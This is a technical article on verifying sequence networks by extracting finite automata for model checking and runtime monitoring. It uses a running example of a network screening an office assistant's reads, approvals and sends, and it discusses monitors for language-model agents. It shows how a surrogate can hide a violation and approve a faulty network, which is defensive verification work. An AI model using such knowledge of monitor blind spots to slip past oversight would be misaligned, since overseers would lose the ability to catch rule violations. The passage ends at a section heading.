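# Using automata extracted from neural networks for runtime monitoring and model checking

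## Networks that decide step by step, and the automata used to check them

A neural network that handles sequences, such as words, sensor readings or a software agent's actions, usually has far too many internal states for anyone to inspect. Automata extraction approximates such a network with a small finite-state machine, which has a handful of states and a transition out of each state for every possible input. An algorithm can then search the machine exhaustively for violations of a rule (model checking), or a program can run the machine alongside the network and warn of problems as they develop (runtime monitoring). Engineers already treat communication protocols and embedded controllers in much the same way. The findings apply to the network only to the extent that the machine behaves like it.

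### Sequence models and their states

The recurrent neural network (RNN) is the sequence model most like a state machine. It carries a list of numbers, called its state vector or hidden state, from one step to the next, and at each step it computes a new vector from the old one and the current input symbol. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) defines an RNN by four items: the length *k* of the vector, a starting vector *h*₀, an update function *f* that maps a vector and a symbol to the next vector, and a function *g* that maps a vector to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). To classify the sequence *xyz*, the network computes *f*(*h*₀, *x*), applies *f* to the result and *y*, does the same with *z*, and applies *g* to the final vector. The network's *language* is the set of sequences it accepts.

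A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, computes each output from its whole context, meaning all the symbols so far. The data it works on grows with the sequence, and no vector of fixed size sums up the past, so its "state" must first be constructed. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) does this for encoder-only transformers, which are suited to classifying text rather than generating it. The method simulates the transformer as a machine with continuous states, then extracts a finite automaton from the simulation.

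It is impossible to check every case for either kind of network. Four symbols make about 1.1 trillion different sequences of length 20, and the definition sets no limit on length. Checking the internal states instead of the inputs is no better. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) point out in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* that an RNN that accepts or rejects sequences is a deterministic state machine, but one that may have infinitely many states. When they tried a crude division, splitting the range of every entry in the state vector in half, it produced 2⁵⁰ cells, about a quadrillion, for the smallest networks in their experiments.

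Testing a sample of sequences, the obvious fallback, can be badly misleading. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses until it made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Their extraction method then found in a few seconds that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling ran for 400 seconds on the same network and found nothing new.

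### A rule, a network and its surrogate

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) works like the RNN just described, but with a finite set of states instead of vectors. It has one starting state, a table that gives exactly one next state for each combination of state and input symbol, and a subset of states marked as accepting. The automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time, keeping only its current state in memory, and outputs yes if it ends in an accepting state.

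An invented example will serve throughout. Suppose that a network screens the actions of an office assistant program. It reads a sequence made of four symbols:

- r: the assistant reads a confidential file
- a: somebody gives approval
- s: the assistant sends a message
- o: any other action

After each symbol the network either passes or blocks the sequence so far. The rule is that no s may follow an r without an a in between. As a DFA, the rule needs three states:

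| Specification state | r | a | s | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear (start) | pending | clear | clear | clear |
| pending | pending | clear | violated | pending |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The accepting states are "clear" and "pending". The third state is absorbing, so no later event, not even an approval, undoes an unapproved send. In computer security, Schneider (2000) draws an earlier, simpler version in *Enforceable Security Policies*, a two-state automaton for the policy that a program may send no messages after it has read a file. The version here adds the approval, which lifts the prohibition.

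An automaton of this sort is a *specification*, the rule that behaviour must obey. People write it either directly as an automaton or as a formula in a temporal logic (a notation for statements such as "always" and "at some point in the future"), which software then translates into an automaton. It normally covers less than the network's whole task. Khmelnitsky and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises valid XML documents, which are text files structured by tags. No DFA can recognise exactly the valid ones, because tags can nest to any depth. But a DFA can express the weaker requirement that a matching closing tag appear somewhere after every opening tag, and one can check whether everything the network accepts meets it.

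Now suppose that an extraction algorithm, having studied the network, returns this second automaton:

| Surrogate state | r | a | s | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0, clear (start) | q1 | q0 | q0 | q0 |
| q1, read pending | q1 | q0 | blocked | q2 |
| q2, pending, one o seen | q1 | q0 | blocked | q0 |
| blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |

The network passes a sequence if the automaton ends in one of the accepting states, q0, q1 or q2. Once the automaton enters "blocked", it never leaves. An o moves it from q1 to q2, and another o moves it back to q0. If the table is right, the network no longer keeps a record of an earlier read after two o's in a row.

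This second automaton is a *surrogate*, a finite-state model that an analyst extracts from the network and examines in its place. Each of its states is an abstract state, which stands for many hidden vectors. The two tables look alike, but the specification records what should happen, while the surrogate is meant to describe what the network actually does. An error in the specification is therefore the fault of whoever wrote the rule, whereas an error in the surrogate can be found only by comparing it with the network's behaviour.

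Papers differ in how they use the term "surrogate". Khmelnitsky and colleagues use "surrogate model" in the sense given here. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, also speak of a surrogate, but they propose using an extracted DFA as the specification for judging networks when the true rule is unknown. This use is riskier because the DFA can reproduce errors learned by the network it was extracted from.

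### Model checking

Model checking is an exhaustive algorithmic check of whether a finite-state model satisfies a specification. When both are DFAs, the surrogate satisfies the specification if the specification accepts every sequence that the surrogate accepts. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to check this. The first step is to swap the accepting and non-accepting states of the specification, which gives its *complement*, an automaton that accepts exactly the forbidden sequences. The second step is to form the *product* of the complement and the surrogate. Each state of the product is a pair of states, one from each automaton, and every input symbol updates both. A pair is accepting if both of its states are. The product therefore accepts exactly the sequences that the surrogate accepts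 and the specification forbids, so the surrogate satisfies the specification if and only if the product accepts no sequences.

To check whether an automaton accepts any sequence, an algorithm searches a finite graph. It starts from the initial pair, follows the arrow for each symbol, records every new pair and continues from those until no new ones appear. If it reaches an accepting pair, the symbols along the path form a *counterexample*, a sequence that violates the specification. If it finishes without reaching one, no counterexample of any length exists, because every sequence ends in a pair already visited. The search time grows linearly with the size of the product. With four surrogate states and three specification states, there are at most twelve pairs to visit, compared with the trillion sequences of length 20.

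A counterexample from this search shows that the surrogate violates the property, but the network may not. Running the network once on that sequence shows whether the network accepts it too; if not, the counterexample is *spurious*. When the search finds no counterexample, there is no sequence to run on the network, and an error in the surrogate may have hidden a real violation.

### Runtime monitors

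Model checking happens before the network is deployed, while a runtime monitor reads a single execution as it unfolds and returns a verdict after each step. Because the execution is still going on, the monitor needs a third verdict besides "satisfied" and "violated". Under the usual definition, which *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) also adopts, the verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation obeys the rule, "violated" if every possible continuation breaks it, and "undecided" otherwise. Bollig (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that the first two verdicts are final, because anything that can still happen after more steps could already have happened before them.

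For the rule about confidential files, the monitor is the specification's table with a marker on the current row. It reports a violation in the row "violated" and gives the verdict "undecided" in the other two. The verdict can never become "satisfied" while the session stays open, because an r and then an s may always come next. In contrast, the first a permanently satisfies a rule such as "an approval occurs at some point", and nothing before that can refute it. Some rules, such as "approvals keep recurring for ever", never receive a verdict, because any finite stretch of behaviour could continue in a way that satisfies the rule or in a way that violates it.

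Such a monitor neither contains nor needs information about the network. Bollig explains that in the classical setting, the designer assumes the system might produce any sequence. So if a rule concerns only events that an observer can see, the specification is enough to detect a violation, and extracting an automaton from the network for that purpose is unnecessary. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) recommends monitoring language models in autonomous systems this way, by supervising their outputs and treating their internal reasoning as opaque.

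The surrogate is useful for tasks beyond detection, such as exhaustive search before deployment, which needs a model to search because a specification alone is not enough. It also helps with prediction. Schneider defined his class of monitors as those that observe only the steps of the execution so far, and noted that these steps are not enough to predict the next ones or to know which alternatives were possible. A model of the system supplies some of that missing information.

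Bollig gives an example in which a monitor reaches a verdict earlier because it includes a model of the system. The system performs routine steps, then exactly one special step, which is either a harmless signal or an error, and after that only routine steps. The rule is that no error ever occurs. After the harmless signal, a monitor without the model must stay undecided because it cannot rule out a later error, whereas a monitor with the model can report "satisfied" at once. This early verdict relies on the model being accurate. If the real system can produce an error after the harmless signal, the correct verdict at that point is still "undecided".

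Predictions can also be probabilistic. Ferrando cites Pro2Guard, which abstracts a language-model agent's behaviour into a Markov chain (a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them) and uses it to anticipate unsafe outcomes. In the running example, such a monitor might raise an alarm in "pending" if a send without approval was likely to follow.

The remaining use of the automaton is to show operators the network's internal state. An operator can learn nothing by inspecting a hidden vector with several hundred entries, but may learn a good deal from an abstract state such as "read pending", provided that the vectors grouped under it lead to the same behaviour.

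### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the share of sequences, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the surrogate's output matches the network's. Accuracy is agreement with the truth, and one can measure it for both the network and the surrogate. Zhou (2004) shows in *Rule Extraction* that the two can conflict. When the network gets an input wrong, the surrogate can't match both the network and the truth, so it must lose either fidelity or accuracy. Zhou concludes that somebody who wants a good, readable classifier should ignore fidelity, while somebody who wants to know how the network works should ignore accuracy and be suspicious of a surrogate that outperforms the network. Checking a network is the second case. In the running example, an extraction procedure that returned the three-state table of the rule itself would be perfectly accurate, but it would hide the memory failure that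 a checker most needs to find.

An accurate network does not guarantee a faithful surrogate either. Wang and colleagues trained several types of RNN on small artificial languages of 0s and 1s, after flipping four of the training labels. One network reached an accuracy of 0.99, yet the DFA they extracted from it agreed with it on only 40 percent of the test strings. That figure comes from a single trial, and grouping the hidden vectors more finely improved the agreement.

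### Origins

The idea of extracting rules from a trained network is older than the present interest in verification. Zhou traces it to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant built expert systems on small neural networks and wanted them to explain their conclusions. In 1992 and 1993, Giles, Omlin and their colleagues published algorithms for extracting DFAs from recurrent networks. The algorithms divided the space of hidden vectors into regions and recorded which region led to which. This worked on the small networks of the time. A 1996 demonstration used eight hidden values, whereas later networks have hundreds or thousands.

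A separate line of research began in 1999 with systems unrelated to neural networks. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed black-box checking for an implementation whose internal design the tester cannot see. A learning algorithm sends the system input sequences and builds a provisional automaton from its responses, and a model checker compares each provisional automaton with the specification. If the checker finds a counterexample, the tester runs it on the real system. The run either confirms a bug or reveals an error in the automaton, which the learner then corrects. Most later users nevertheless ran the model checker only once, on the final automaton. Pellen and colleagues compared the two approaches on 77 models of protocol implementations and controllers. When the full model could be learned, checking every provisional automaton found violations with 3.4 percent of the queries needed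 when checking only the final one.

The two lines met in 2018, when Weiss and colleagues used a trained RNN as the teacher for L\*, a learning algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* relies on two kinds of query. A *membership query* requests the label of one chosen sequence, which the network supplies by classifying it. An *equivalence query* checks whether the current automaton agrees with the network on every sequence. Nobody has a practical way to answer this exactly for a neural network, so every method in this family relies on some approximation. Two years later, Khmelnitsky and colleagues put the model checker inside the learning loop, as black-box checking prescribes, so that the specification guided the extraction from the start.

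## How a finite-state surrogate is extracted from a network

Extraction methods require different kinds of access to the network. Query learning needs only the network's outputs for chosen sequences. Clustering needs its hidden vectors, and spectral learning needs numerical outputs, such as probabilities, for a large collection of sequences. The kind of access also determines the type of automaton extracted and the errors to expect in it.

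### Learning from the network's answers

L\* records the network's outputs in an *observation table*, with a row for each prefix (the beginning of a sequence) and a column for each suffix (a possible continuation). Each cell holds the output for the prefix followed by the suffix. Two prefixes with different rows cannot lead to the same state, because the network's outputs differ for at least one suffix. L\* treats prefixes with equal rows as leading to the same state until it finds a suffix that distinguishes them.

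Suppose the screening network from the running example behaves exactly like the four-state surrogate. L\* starts with the empty prefix, the empty suffix and the four single symbols. The network passes all these sequences, so the first *hypothesis* (the provisional automaton) has one state and accepts everything. An equivalence query must now find a sequence on which the hypothesis and the network disagree. One such sequence is rs, a read followed directly by a send, which the network blocks. L\* adds the suffix s as a column. The prefix r differs from the empty prefix in that column, so r becomes a separate state, and rs soon becomes another. L\* then uses the table to determine the transitions. For example, the row for ro equals the row for r, so the symbol o leads from that state back to itself.

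This second hypothesis has three states and is identical to the specification, so it lacks the network's memory failure. The shortest sequence that exposes the error is roos, which the network passes and the hypothesis rejects. From this counterexample L\* derives the suffix os, which separates r from ro:

| Prefix | no suffix | s | os | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | pass | pass | pass | q0 |
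| r | pass | block | block | q1 |
| ro | pass | block | pass | q2 |
| rs | block | block | block | blocked |

Every one-symbol extension of these prefixes now has a row equal to one of the four, and the third hypothesis matches the network. Including the extensions, the table has 17 rows and 51 cells.

If the network's language is regular (some DFA recognises it) and every equivalence query gets a correct answer, L\* ends with the smallest DFA for that language. Weiss and colleagues stress that even when the search for counterexamples is imperfect, concrete inputs to the network justify every separate state of the result. The surrogate therefore contains no distinctions that the network doesn't make. Its typical error is to merge two situations into one state although the network treats them differently. In the example, a search that stopped one counterexample early would have missed q2.

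### The search for counterexamples

The result therefore depends on how well a method approximates the equivalence query. The simplest approximation compares the hypothesis with the network on random sequences, as Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine did in 2018. It needs no access to the network's internals, but it can easily miss rare disagreements. Of the 256 sequences of four symbols, only roos reveals that the three-state hypothesis differs from the network. If the two disagree on one sequence in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 37 percent chance of missing every disagreement.

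Weiss and colleagues use the hidden vectors to direct the search. Their method starts with the whole space of vectors as a single cell and divides it as needed. It explores the cells and the hypothesis together, starting from the initial vector and trying every symbol. If the network and the hypothesis classify a sequence differently, that sequence is a counterexample. Two sequences may also lead to the same cell but to different states of the hypothesis. Because L\* proposes only minimal automata, some suffix must separate those two states, so the method appends it to both sequences and runs them through the network. If the hypothesis is wrong about either extended sequence, that sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise, the network also distinguishes the two original sequences, so the cell is too coarse and the method splits it in two. The first split is more aggressive and cuts the space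 along ten dimensions at once, because a search that begins with one cell may otherwise accept a very small, wrong automaton.

The search ends when the cells and the hypothesis agree, or when time runs out. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement does not prove that the hypothesis matches the network, and in one of their experiments the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network badly. Most results were much better. They trained networks on the seven Tomita grammars, small languages of 0s and 1s that serve as a standard benchmark, and recovered the correct automaton for each in under two seconds. In 54 more experiments on randomly generated automata, with a limit of 30 seconds, 36 of the extracted automata accepted exactly the language on which the network had been trained. For one type of network trained on ten-state automata, eight of nine extracted DFAs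 had 10 or 11 states (the ninth had 155), and average agreement with the network stayed at or above 99.8 percent, even on sequences of 1,000 symbols.

The comparison with random sampling used a harder language, strings of letters with balanced parentheses. Each method had 400 seconds per network. On a GRU network (a common RNN design), the DFA from directed search agreed with the network on 99.98 percent of the training strings, and the DFA from random sampling agreed on 87.12 percent. Directed search found ten counterexamples, while random sampling found two, the second after 32.6 seconds. One of the ten was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, even though it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

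Conformance testing, a technique for comparing software with a model of it, again uses only the network's answers, with tests based on the hypothesis. Each test starts with a prefix that leads to a chosen state of the hypothesis, adds a few arbitrary symbols, and ends with a suffix that distinguishes the hypothesis's states. For the three-state hypothesis above, an exhaustive test set that allows for one missing state has at most 130 sequences, including roos. This set will expose any error in the hypothesis if the true machine has at most one extra state. An RNN comes with no such bound, and allowing for each further state multiplies the number of tests by roughly the size of the alphabet. Even so, *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) used conformance testing to find counterexamples to automata produced by other extraction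 techniques.

A competition in spring 2023 independently tested the approach. The organisers handed out trained networks and scored participants' simpler models on agreement with the network, memory use and speed (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *TAYSIR Competition*). The winning entry combined automata learning with conformance testing (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023, *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*). For six of the eleven networks trained to accept or reject sequences, its DFAs had between 2 and 18 states and matched the network on every test sequence or all but a few in 100,000.

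Further testing by the winners made those scores less reassuring. One eight-state DFA had made no errors on the test sequences, but it grew to ten states after a stronger conformance test. For the network with the 18-state DFA, stronger testing found many more counterexamples, and the hypothesis grew substantially. A surrogate can therefore make no errors on a test set drawn from ordinary data and still lack states that the network has.

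### When no finite automaton fits

Balanced parentheses, like nested XML tags, form a language that no DFA recognises. L\* never finishes on such a language, but Weiss and colleagues found that each DFA it proposed handled nesting correctly up to some depth, and that each counterexample raised the depth by one. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* presents an algorithm that recovers the rules behind this pattern and converts them into a context-free grammar, which can describe unlimited nesting. Stopping at one of the intermediate DFAs instead gives a surrogate that is reliable only up to a certain depth.

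A network can also fail to be regular because it learned its task badly. In the email experiment, L\* proposed a DFA with 134 states after 178 seconds, and this DFA classified the training set hardly better than guessing would. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what the network had learned. They saw the same pattern whenever a network had failed to generalise. Extraction quickly found several misclassified strings, then produced a large automaton, and then timed out. The misclassified strings are real errors of the network and useful in themselves, but the automaton is of little use as a surrogate.

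Results in the competition varied widely between networks. For one network, Muškardin and colleagues enlarged the DFA from 200 to 7,708 states, which cut the error rate by little more than a third, to 7.5 percent as measured by the organisers. For three others, they used a learning algorithm that adds one state per round and stopped it after 200, 1,500 and 500 rounds. These DFAs disagreed with their networks on 0.7, 1.5 and 0.8 percent of the test sequences, so a non-regular network can still have a close finite approximation on the relevant data. They found no usable structure in another network, which was trained to recognise enzymes from protein sequences. The extracted model was wrong about a third of the time, no better than the organisers' crude baseline.

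One of the close approximations came from another network trained on the same protein data. That network classified only 60 percent of proteins correctly, compared with 73 percent for the network on which extraction failed. How easily an automaton can be extracted depends on the function the network computes, and a network that has learned less may be much easier to copy.

### Grouping hidden states

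Clustering derives the automaton's states from the network's hidden vectors. An analyst runs the network on a set of sequences and records the hidden vector after every symbol. If the vectors are long, projecting them onto the few directions in which they vary most makes them easier to compare. The analyst then groups the vectors, either with a fixed grid or with an algorithm such as *k*-means, which places *k* centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. Each group becomes an abstract state, and the analyst counts how often each symbol led from one state to another. Keeping only the most frequent successor for each state and symbol gives a DFA, while keeping the proportions gives a *probabilistic automaton*, whose transitions have probabilities.

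This route needs access to the internals and a representative set of sequences, but no equivalence query. Its typical error is to group vectors that have different futures. In the running example, the vectors for q1 and q2 might lie close together and end up in one group, "pending". On uniformly random sequences, an o in this group then leads back into it about four times out of five, because most of the vectors belong to q1, and otherwise leads to q0. Since the most frequent successor is "pending" itself, the extracted DFA is again identical to the specification and omits the memory failure. The probabilistic version includes the failure but describes it incorrectly. In it, the network forgets a read with probability one in five at every o, whereas the real network never forgets at the first o and always forgets at the second. This probability results from merging q1 and q2, and it changes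 with the sequences that the analyst recorded.

A finer grouping reduces the mixing but makes the automaton larger. Weiss and colleagues tried a crude version that split the range of every vector entry in two. The resulting DFAs often had over 60,000 states and were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds. They often agreed with the network on more than 99 percent of the sequences they covered, but they covered almost no sequences of 1,000 symbols. Part of that agreement may be misleading, because with so many cells nearly every vector can have its own.

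Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, keep the number of groups small and try to recover some of the history that grouping loses. They run the training sequences through the network, replace each hidden vector with the label of its *k*-means cluster, and append the final classification. The label sequences form a tree in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch, and each node records how many sequences pass through it. A learning algorithm called AAlergia then merges nodes that end in the same cluster and have similar probabilities for every continuation. The permitted difference for a node that *F* sequences reach is proportional to √(log *F* / *F*), so nodes that more sequences reach must match more closely. One cluster can become several states if the clusters visited earlier affect what follows.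 The procedure starts with two clusters and adds one at a time until the automaton reaches the fidelity the user asked for.

Dong and colleagues tested this on 20 networks with 512-entry hidden vectors, trained on the Tomita grammars, balanced parentheses and two collections of film reviews. Compared with a DFA built from the most frequent transitions between clusters, it raised fidelity, averaged over each task's networks, from 64 to 94 percent on the Tomita grammars, from 55 to 85 percent on parentheses, and from 64 to 89 percent and 62 to 96 percent on the two review collections. The method of Weiss and colleagues did better on the artificial languages, by an average of 3.4 percentage points, but timed out on both review collections, one of which has a vocabulary of 20,995 words.

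These fidelity figures need careful reading because the network does much of the processing before the automaton begins. The network first processes the review, clustering turns the network's hidden vectors into labels, and the automaton uses those labels, rather than the review's words, to compute which verdict is more probable. Dong and colleagues say they intend the automaton as an aid to interpretation, and its design suits a monitor that runs beside the network. Its drawback for model checking is that its alphabet consists of clusters, so a rule about words can't be expressed directly in it.

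Whether clusters correspond to real states at all is a question that Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested on a large scale. They chose 59 regular languages with known minimal automata of up to 12 states and trained 1,416 networks of four types on them. After excluding those with an accuracy below 80 percent, they had 1,350. They ran each network and the true automaton in step on 2,000 sequences, which gave about 10,000 hidden vectors per network, each with a known state. Their measure, *ambiguity*, is the entropy of the true states within a cluster:

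ambiguity = −Σ *p*(*q*) log *p*(*q*)

Here *p*(*q*) is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to state *q*, and the base of the logarithm is the number of states. The ambiguity is 0 when all the vectors belong to one state and 1 when they are divided equally among all the states. The merged group in the running example, with four fifths of its vectors from q1 and one fifth from q2, has an ambiguity of 0.36.

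Given the true labels, a simple classifier (logistic regression) could separate the states perfectly in 91 percent of the networks, so the information about the states was nearly always present. Clustering, which doesn't use labels, did less well. With eight times as many clusters as true states, *k*-means was perfect in 58 percent of cases. Its ambiguity averaged only 0.018 but reached 0.67 in the worst case. Another algorithm, mean shift, produced perfect clusters for 1,331 of the 1,350 networks, but it sometimes needed 1,500 clusters for about 2,500 vectors, or fewer than two vectors per cluster on average. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on clustering alone in safety-critical applications.

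Two features of the design limit how far that result extends. Ambiguity was measured against the automaton of the training language, so a network that had learned a slightly different language could count as ambiguous even if the clusters fitted its own behaviour perfectly. The languages were also small and regular, which is the most favourable case for finding discrete states. Within that setting, ambiguity fell as training progressed and accuracy rose. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, found a related effect with a different extraction method, which merges states as algorithms related to AAlergia do in grammatical inference. Extraction worked better from networks that kept training after they had learned the language perfectly, which Merrill and Tsilivis attribute to compression of the network's internal state space. Two networks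 with the same accuracy may therefore differ a good deal in how well an automaton can represent them.

The competition organisers' baseline clustered the network's states with *k*-means and computed transitions by feeding the network each symbol from the centre of a cluster. A centre is an average, so it may not be a state the network ever reaches. On six of the networks, this baseline was wrong on 45 to 52 percent of the test sequences, about the same as random guessing, while the query-learned DFAs were wrong on at most 7.5 percent. But this comparison exaggerates the weakness of clustering, because Eyraud and colleagues had left out the networks on which their baseline worked perfectly.

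### Weighted automata and the Hankel matrix

A network that outputs probabilities gives more information than a yes or no, and a *weighted automaton* can use it. Instead of a single current state, it carries a list of numbers, one per state. Each input symbol has a matrix that transforms the list, and a final vector turns the result into one number. For the sequence *xyz*, with starting vector *ν* and final vector *τ*, the output is

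*f*(*xyz*) = *ν* · *M*ₓ · *M*ᵧ · *M*_z · *τ*

A DFA is the special case in which the list holds a single 1 and otherwise zeros.

Spectral learning finds these matrices with linear algebra. It starts from the *Hankel matrix*, an infinite table with a row for every prefix *p*, a column for every suffix *s*, and the network's output *f*(*ps*) as the entry. The observation table of L\* is a finite piece of this matrix for yes-or-no answers. L\* counts different rows, whereas spectral learning counts independent ones, meaning rows that are not weighted sums of others. This count is the matrix's *rank*. Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved in 1961 that a weighted automaton with finitely many states can compute *f* exactly when the rank is finite, and the rank is then the number of states needed. With pass as 1 and block as 0, the row for rs in the table above is all zeros, and the other three rows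 are independent. Three weighted states are therefore enough for the four-state example, since "blocked" needs no state of its own.

In practice, one fills a finite block *H* of the matrix and, for each symbol *x*, a second block *H*ₓ with the entries *f*(*pxs*). A singular value decomposition writes *H* as a sum of simple layers of decreasing size. Keeping the *r* largest gives *H* ≈ *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, and the matrix for each symbol follows from it:

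*M*ₓ = Σ^(−1/2) *U*ᵀ *H*ₓ *V* Σ^(−1/2)

The row and column of the empty sequence supply the starting and final vectors. The automaton is exact if the block captures the full rank and *r* equals that rank. Otherwise, errors come from the layers left out and from sequences outside the block. The weights may also be negative, so a tool that checks Markov chains cannot take them as probabilities, even though the automaton can predict well.

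Some methods extract a surrogate using only the network's numerical outputs for chosen sequences, without access to its internals. Eyraud and colleagues, who organised the competition, used a spectral method as the baseline for the ten networks that modelled probabilities. Muškardin and colleagues used query learning and had a smaller squared error on all ten. They sorted each network's outputs into 10 to 200 intervals and learned automata whose states each output one interval, which turned the numerical problem back into a discrete one. The organisers offered their baseline as a worked example, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a carefully tuned spectral method could do.

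### Transformers

Query learning and spectral learning need only a network's outputs, so they work on a transformer unchanged. Clustering also needs a state vector, which someone must first construct for a transformer. A large vocabulary is an obstacle for all the methods. L\* must fill a table with a row for every combination of state and symbol and a column for every suffix, so 100 states, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten suffixes require 50 million answers.

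Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose to solve the problem in general. They claim a formal reduction from decoder-only transformers, the type that generates text, to weighted automata, by way of an RNN. Their starting point is the attention mechanism. Every symbol *i* supplies a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ, and the last symbol supplies a query *q*. Attention returns an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query:

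*h* = Σ *v*ᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ)

An RNN can compute this average one symbol at a time if it stores the logarithm of the total weight so far and the average so far. As printed, the construction divides by the total weight twice, so for a single symbol it returns *v*₁/exp(*q*·*k*₁) instead of *v*₁, the value attention returns. Omitting the last division fixes this.

The query is a more serious problem because it belongs to the last symbol, yet the RNN needs it from the first step. The construction therefore yields a separate computation for every position instead of a single machine that reads from left to right. With one layer, this can be avoided. The query in the paper's definition depends only on the symbol, so an RNN could keep one running average for every symbol that might come last. In a second layer, however, queries depend on the whole preceding context, and the number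 of possible queries no longer has a fixed limit. The definition also leaves out much of a working transformer, including multiple layers, positional information and the feed-forward blocks between attention layers.

The automaton is extracted from the RNN by spectral learning, and the theorem guarantees exact agreement only up to a chosen length. A weighted automaton can match any function on finitely many sequences, if necessary by using one state for every prefix. The number of states therefore matters most, and the theorem sets no useful limit on it. Over unlimited lengths, a finite weighted automaton may be unable to compute even a single attention layer. For example, a layer that weights all symbols equally and assigns the value 1 to a and 0 to b outputs *m*/(*m* + *n*) after *m* a's followed by *n* b's. The matrix with these entries has full rank at every size, so by Schützenberger's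 theorem no finite weighted automaton computes this function for all lengths. A small automaton may still approximate it well up to a fixed length, because most components of the matrix's decomposition are tiny.

The paper establishes an approximation scheme for one simplified layer on short sequences. The claim of a general reduction does not follow from this. Agarwal and colleagues have not run any experiments, which they attribute to the size of their matrix. It has a row for every sequence up to the chosen length, so with 33 symbols and a maximum length of four, it has 1.2 million rows, as many columns, and about 1.5 trillion entries.

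They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution lies within a distance *ε* of a given automaton's. The theorem states that the test gives the right verdict whether the distance is above or below *ε*, but the proof relies on an existing test that is guaranteed only to accept below *ε*/3 and to reject above *ε*. The proof therefore doesn't cover distances between *ε*/3 and *ε*.

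Experiments on transformers have been much smaller. The competition included a single-block transformer with 12-dimensional vectors that classified sequences over 64 symbols. Muškardin and colleagues extracted a two-state DFA from it that made no errors on the test set. This is a success for query learning, but a two-state DFA has little structure to discover, and the organisers had deliberately picked the accurate transformer that needed the least computation among those they could train.

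The other transformer in the competition predicted text over 33 symbols and had eight blocks with vectors of 256 numbers. For this model, the organisers sampled prefixes and suffixes instead of using the full matrix, which makes spectral extraction feasible but loses the guarantee for all sequences up to a given length. Muškardin and colleagues learned an automaton with 1,412 states, the largest of their ten in this part of the competition. Its squared error was 28 percent below that of the spectral baseline, whereas on several of the recurrent networks their error was more than 99 percent below the baseline. The transformer error was still less than one millionth, but Eyraud and colleagues note that such errors are tiny for every entrant, and they had to rescale them before they could affect the ranking.

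## Model checking an extracted automaton against a specification

### Extracting first, then checking

The simplest procedure is to extract a surrogate from the network and then search its product with the complement of the specification. For the screening network, the search starts at the pair (q0, clear) and works outwards, one symbol at a time, until it reaches a violation:

| Symbols read | New pairs (surrogate, specification) |
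|---|---|
| 0 | (q0, clear) |
| 1 | (q1, pending) |
| 2 | (q2, pending), (blocked, violated) |
| 3 | (q0, pending) |
| 4 | (q0, violated) |

The last pair is a violation because the surrogate passes a sequence that breaks the rule. The path to it spells "roos" (a read, two other actions and a send). The search tries shorter sequences first, so no shorter counterexample exists. The pair (blocked, violated) is harmless because the surrogate blocks the sequence that breaks the rule.

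The fault lies at the pair (q0, pending), where the surrogate is back in its starting state, as if no read had taken place, while the specification still requires an approval. The symbol o leads from this pair back to itself, so any number of further o's can come before the s. One search therefore yields a family of counterexamples (rooos, roooos and so on) with the same cause.

These results are about the surrogate, and a wrong surrogate can mislead in two ways. L\*'s earlier hypotheses for this network show both. The first hypothesis accepts everything, so the model checker returns the counterexample rs, which a single query to the network shows to be spurious. The second hypothesis is identical to the specification, so the model checker reports "satisfied", even though the network accepts roos, which the specification forbids. The analyst can't detect this error from the model checker's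 result, and one who stopped extracting at this point would approve a network that violates the specification.

Spurious counterexamples are also a problem in practice. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network on the action sequences of a car's cruise controller. Their rule allowed a braking action only if the car had accelerated since the last one. They tried to extract a DFA ten times at two levels of precision, with a limit of 200 seconds per attempt. Seven attempts finished, and five of the resulting automata violated the rule. The network rejected every counterexample from the model checker. Mayr and colleagues then drew two million random sequences for each of the five automata and found no real violation.

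If the surrogate accepted every sequence that the network accepts, a verdict of "satisfied" would also hold for the network. This would rule out false verdicts of "satisfied", the more dangerous of the two failures, and leave only spurious counterexamples. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) work towards such surrogates for networks that read numbers instead of symbols. Their automata have intervals on the transitions, and widening an interval or merging two states can only add to the sequences accepted. The resulting automaton therefore accepts every recorded sequence that the network accepted. Slimi and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reject unrecorded sequences that the network accepts, so the guarantee covers only the recordings. In their tests, the automata had at most four states and matched the networks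 on every test sequence, but these networks had learned small regular languages almost perfectly.

### Letting the specification direct the extraction

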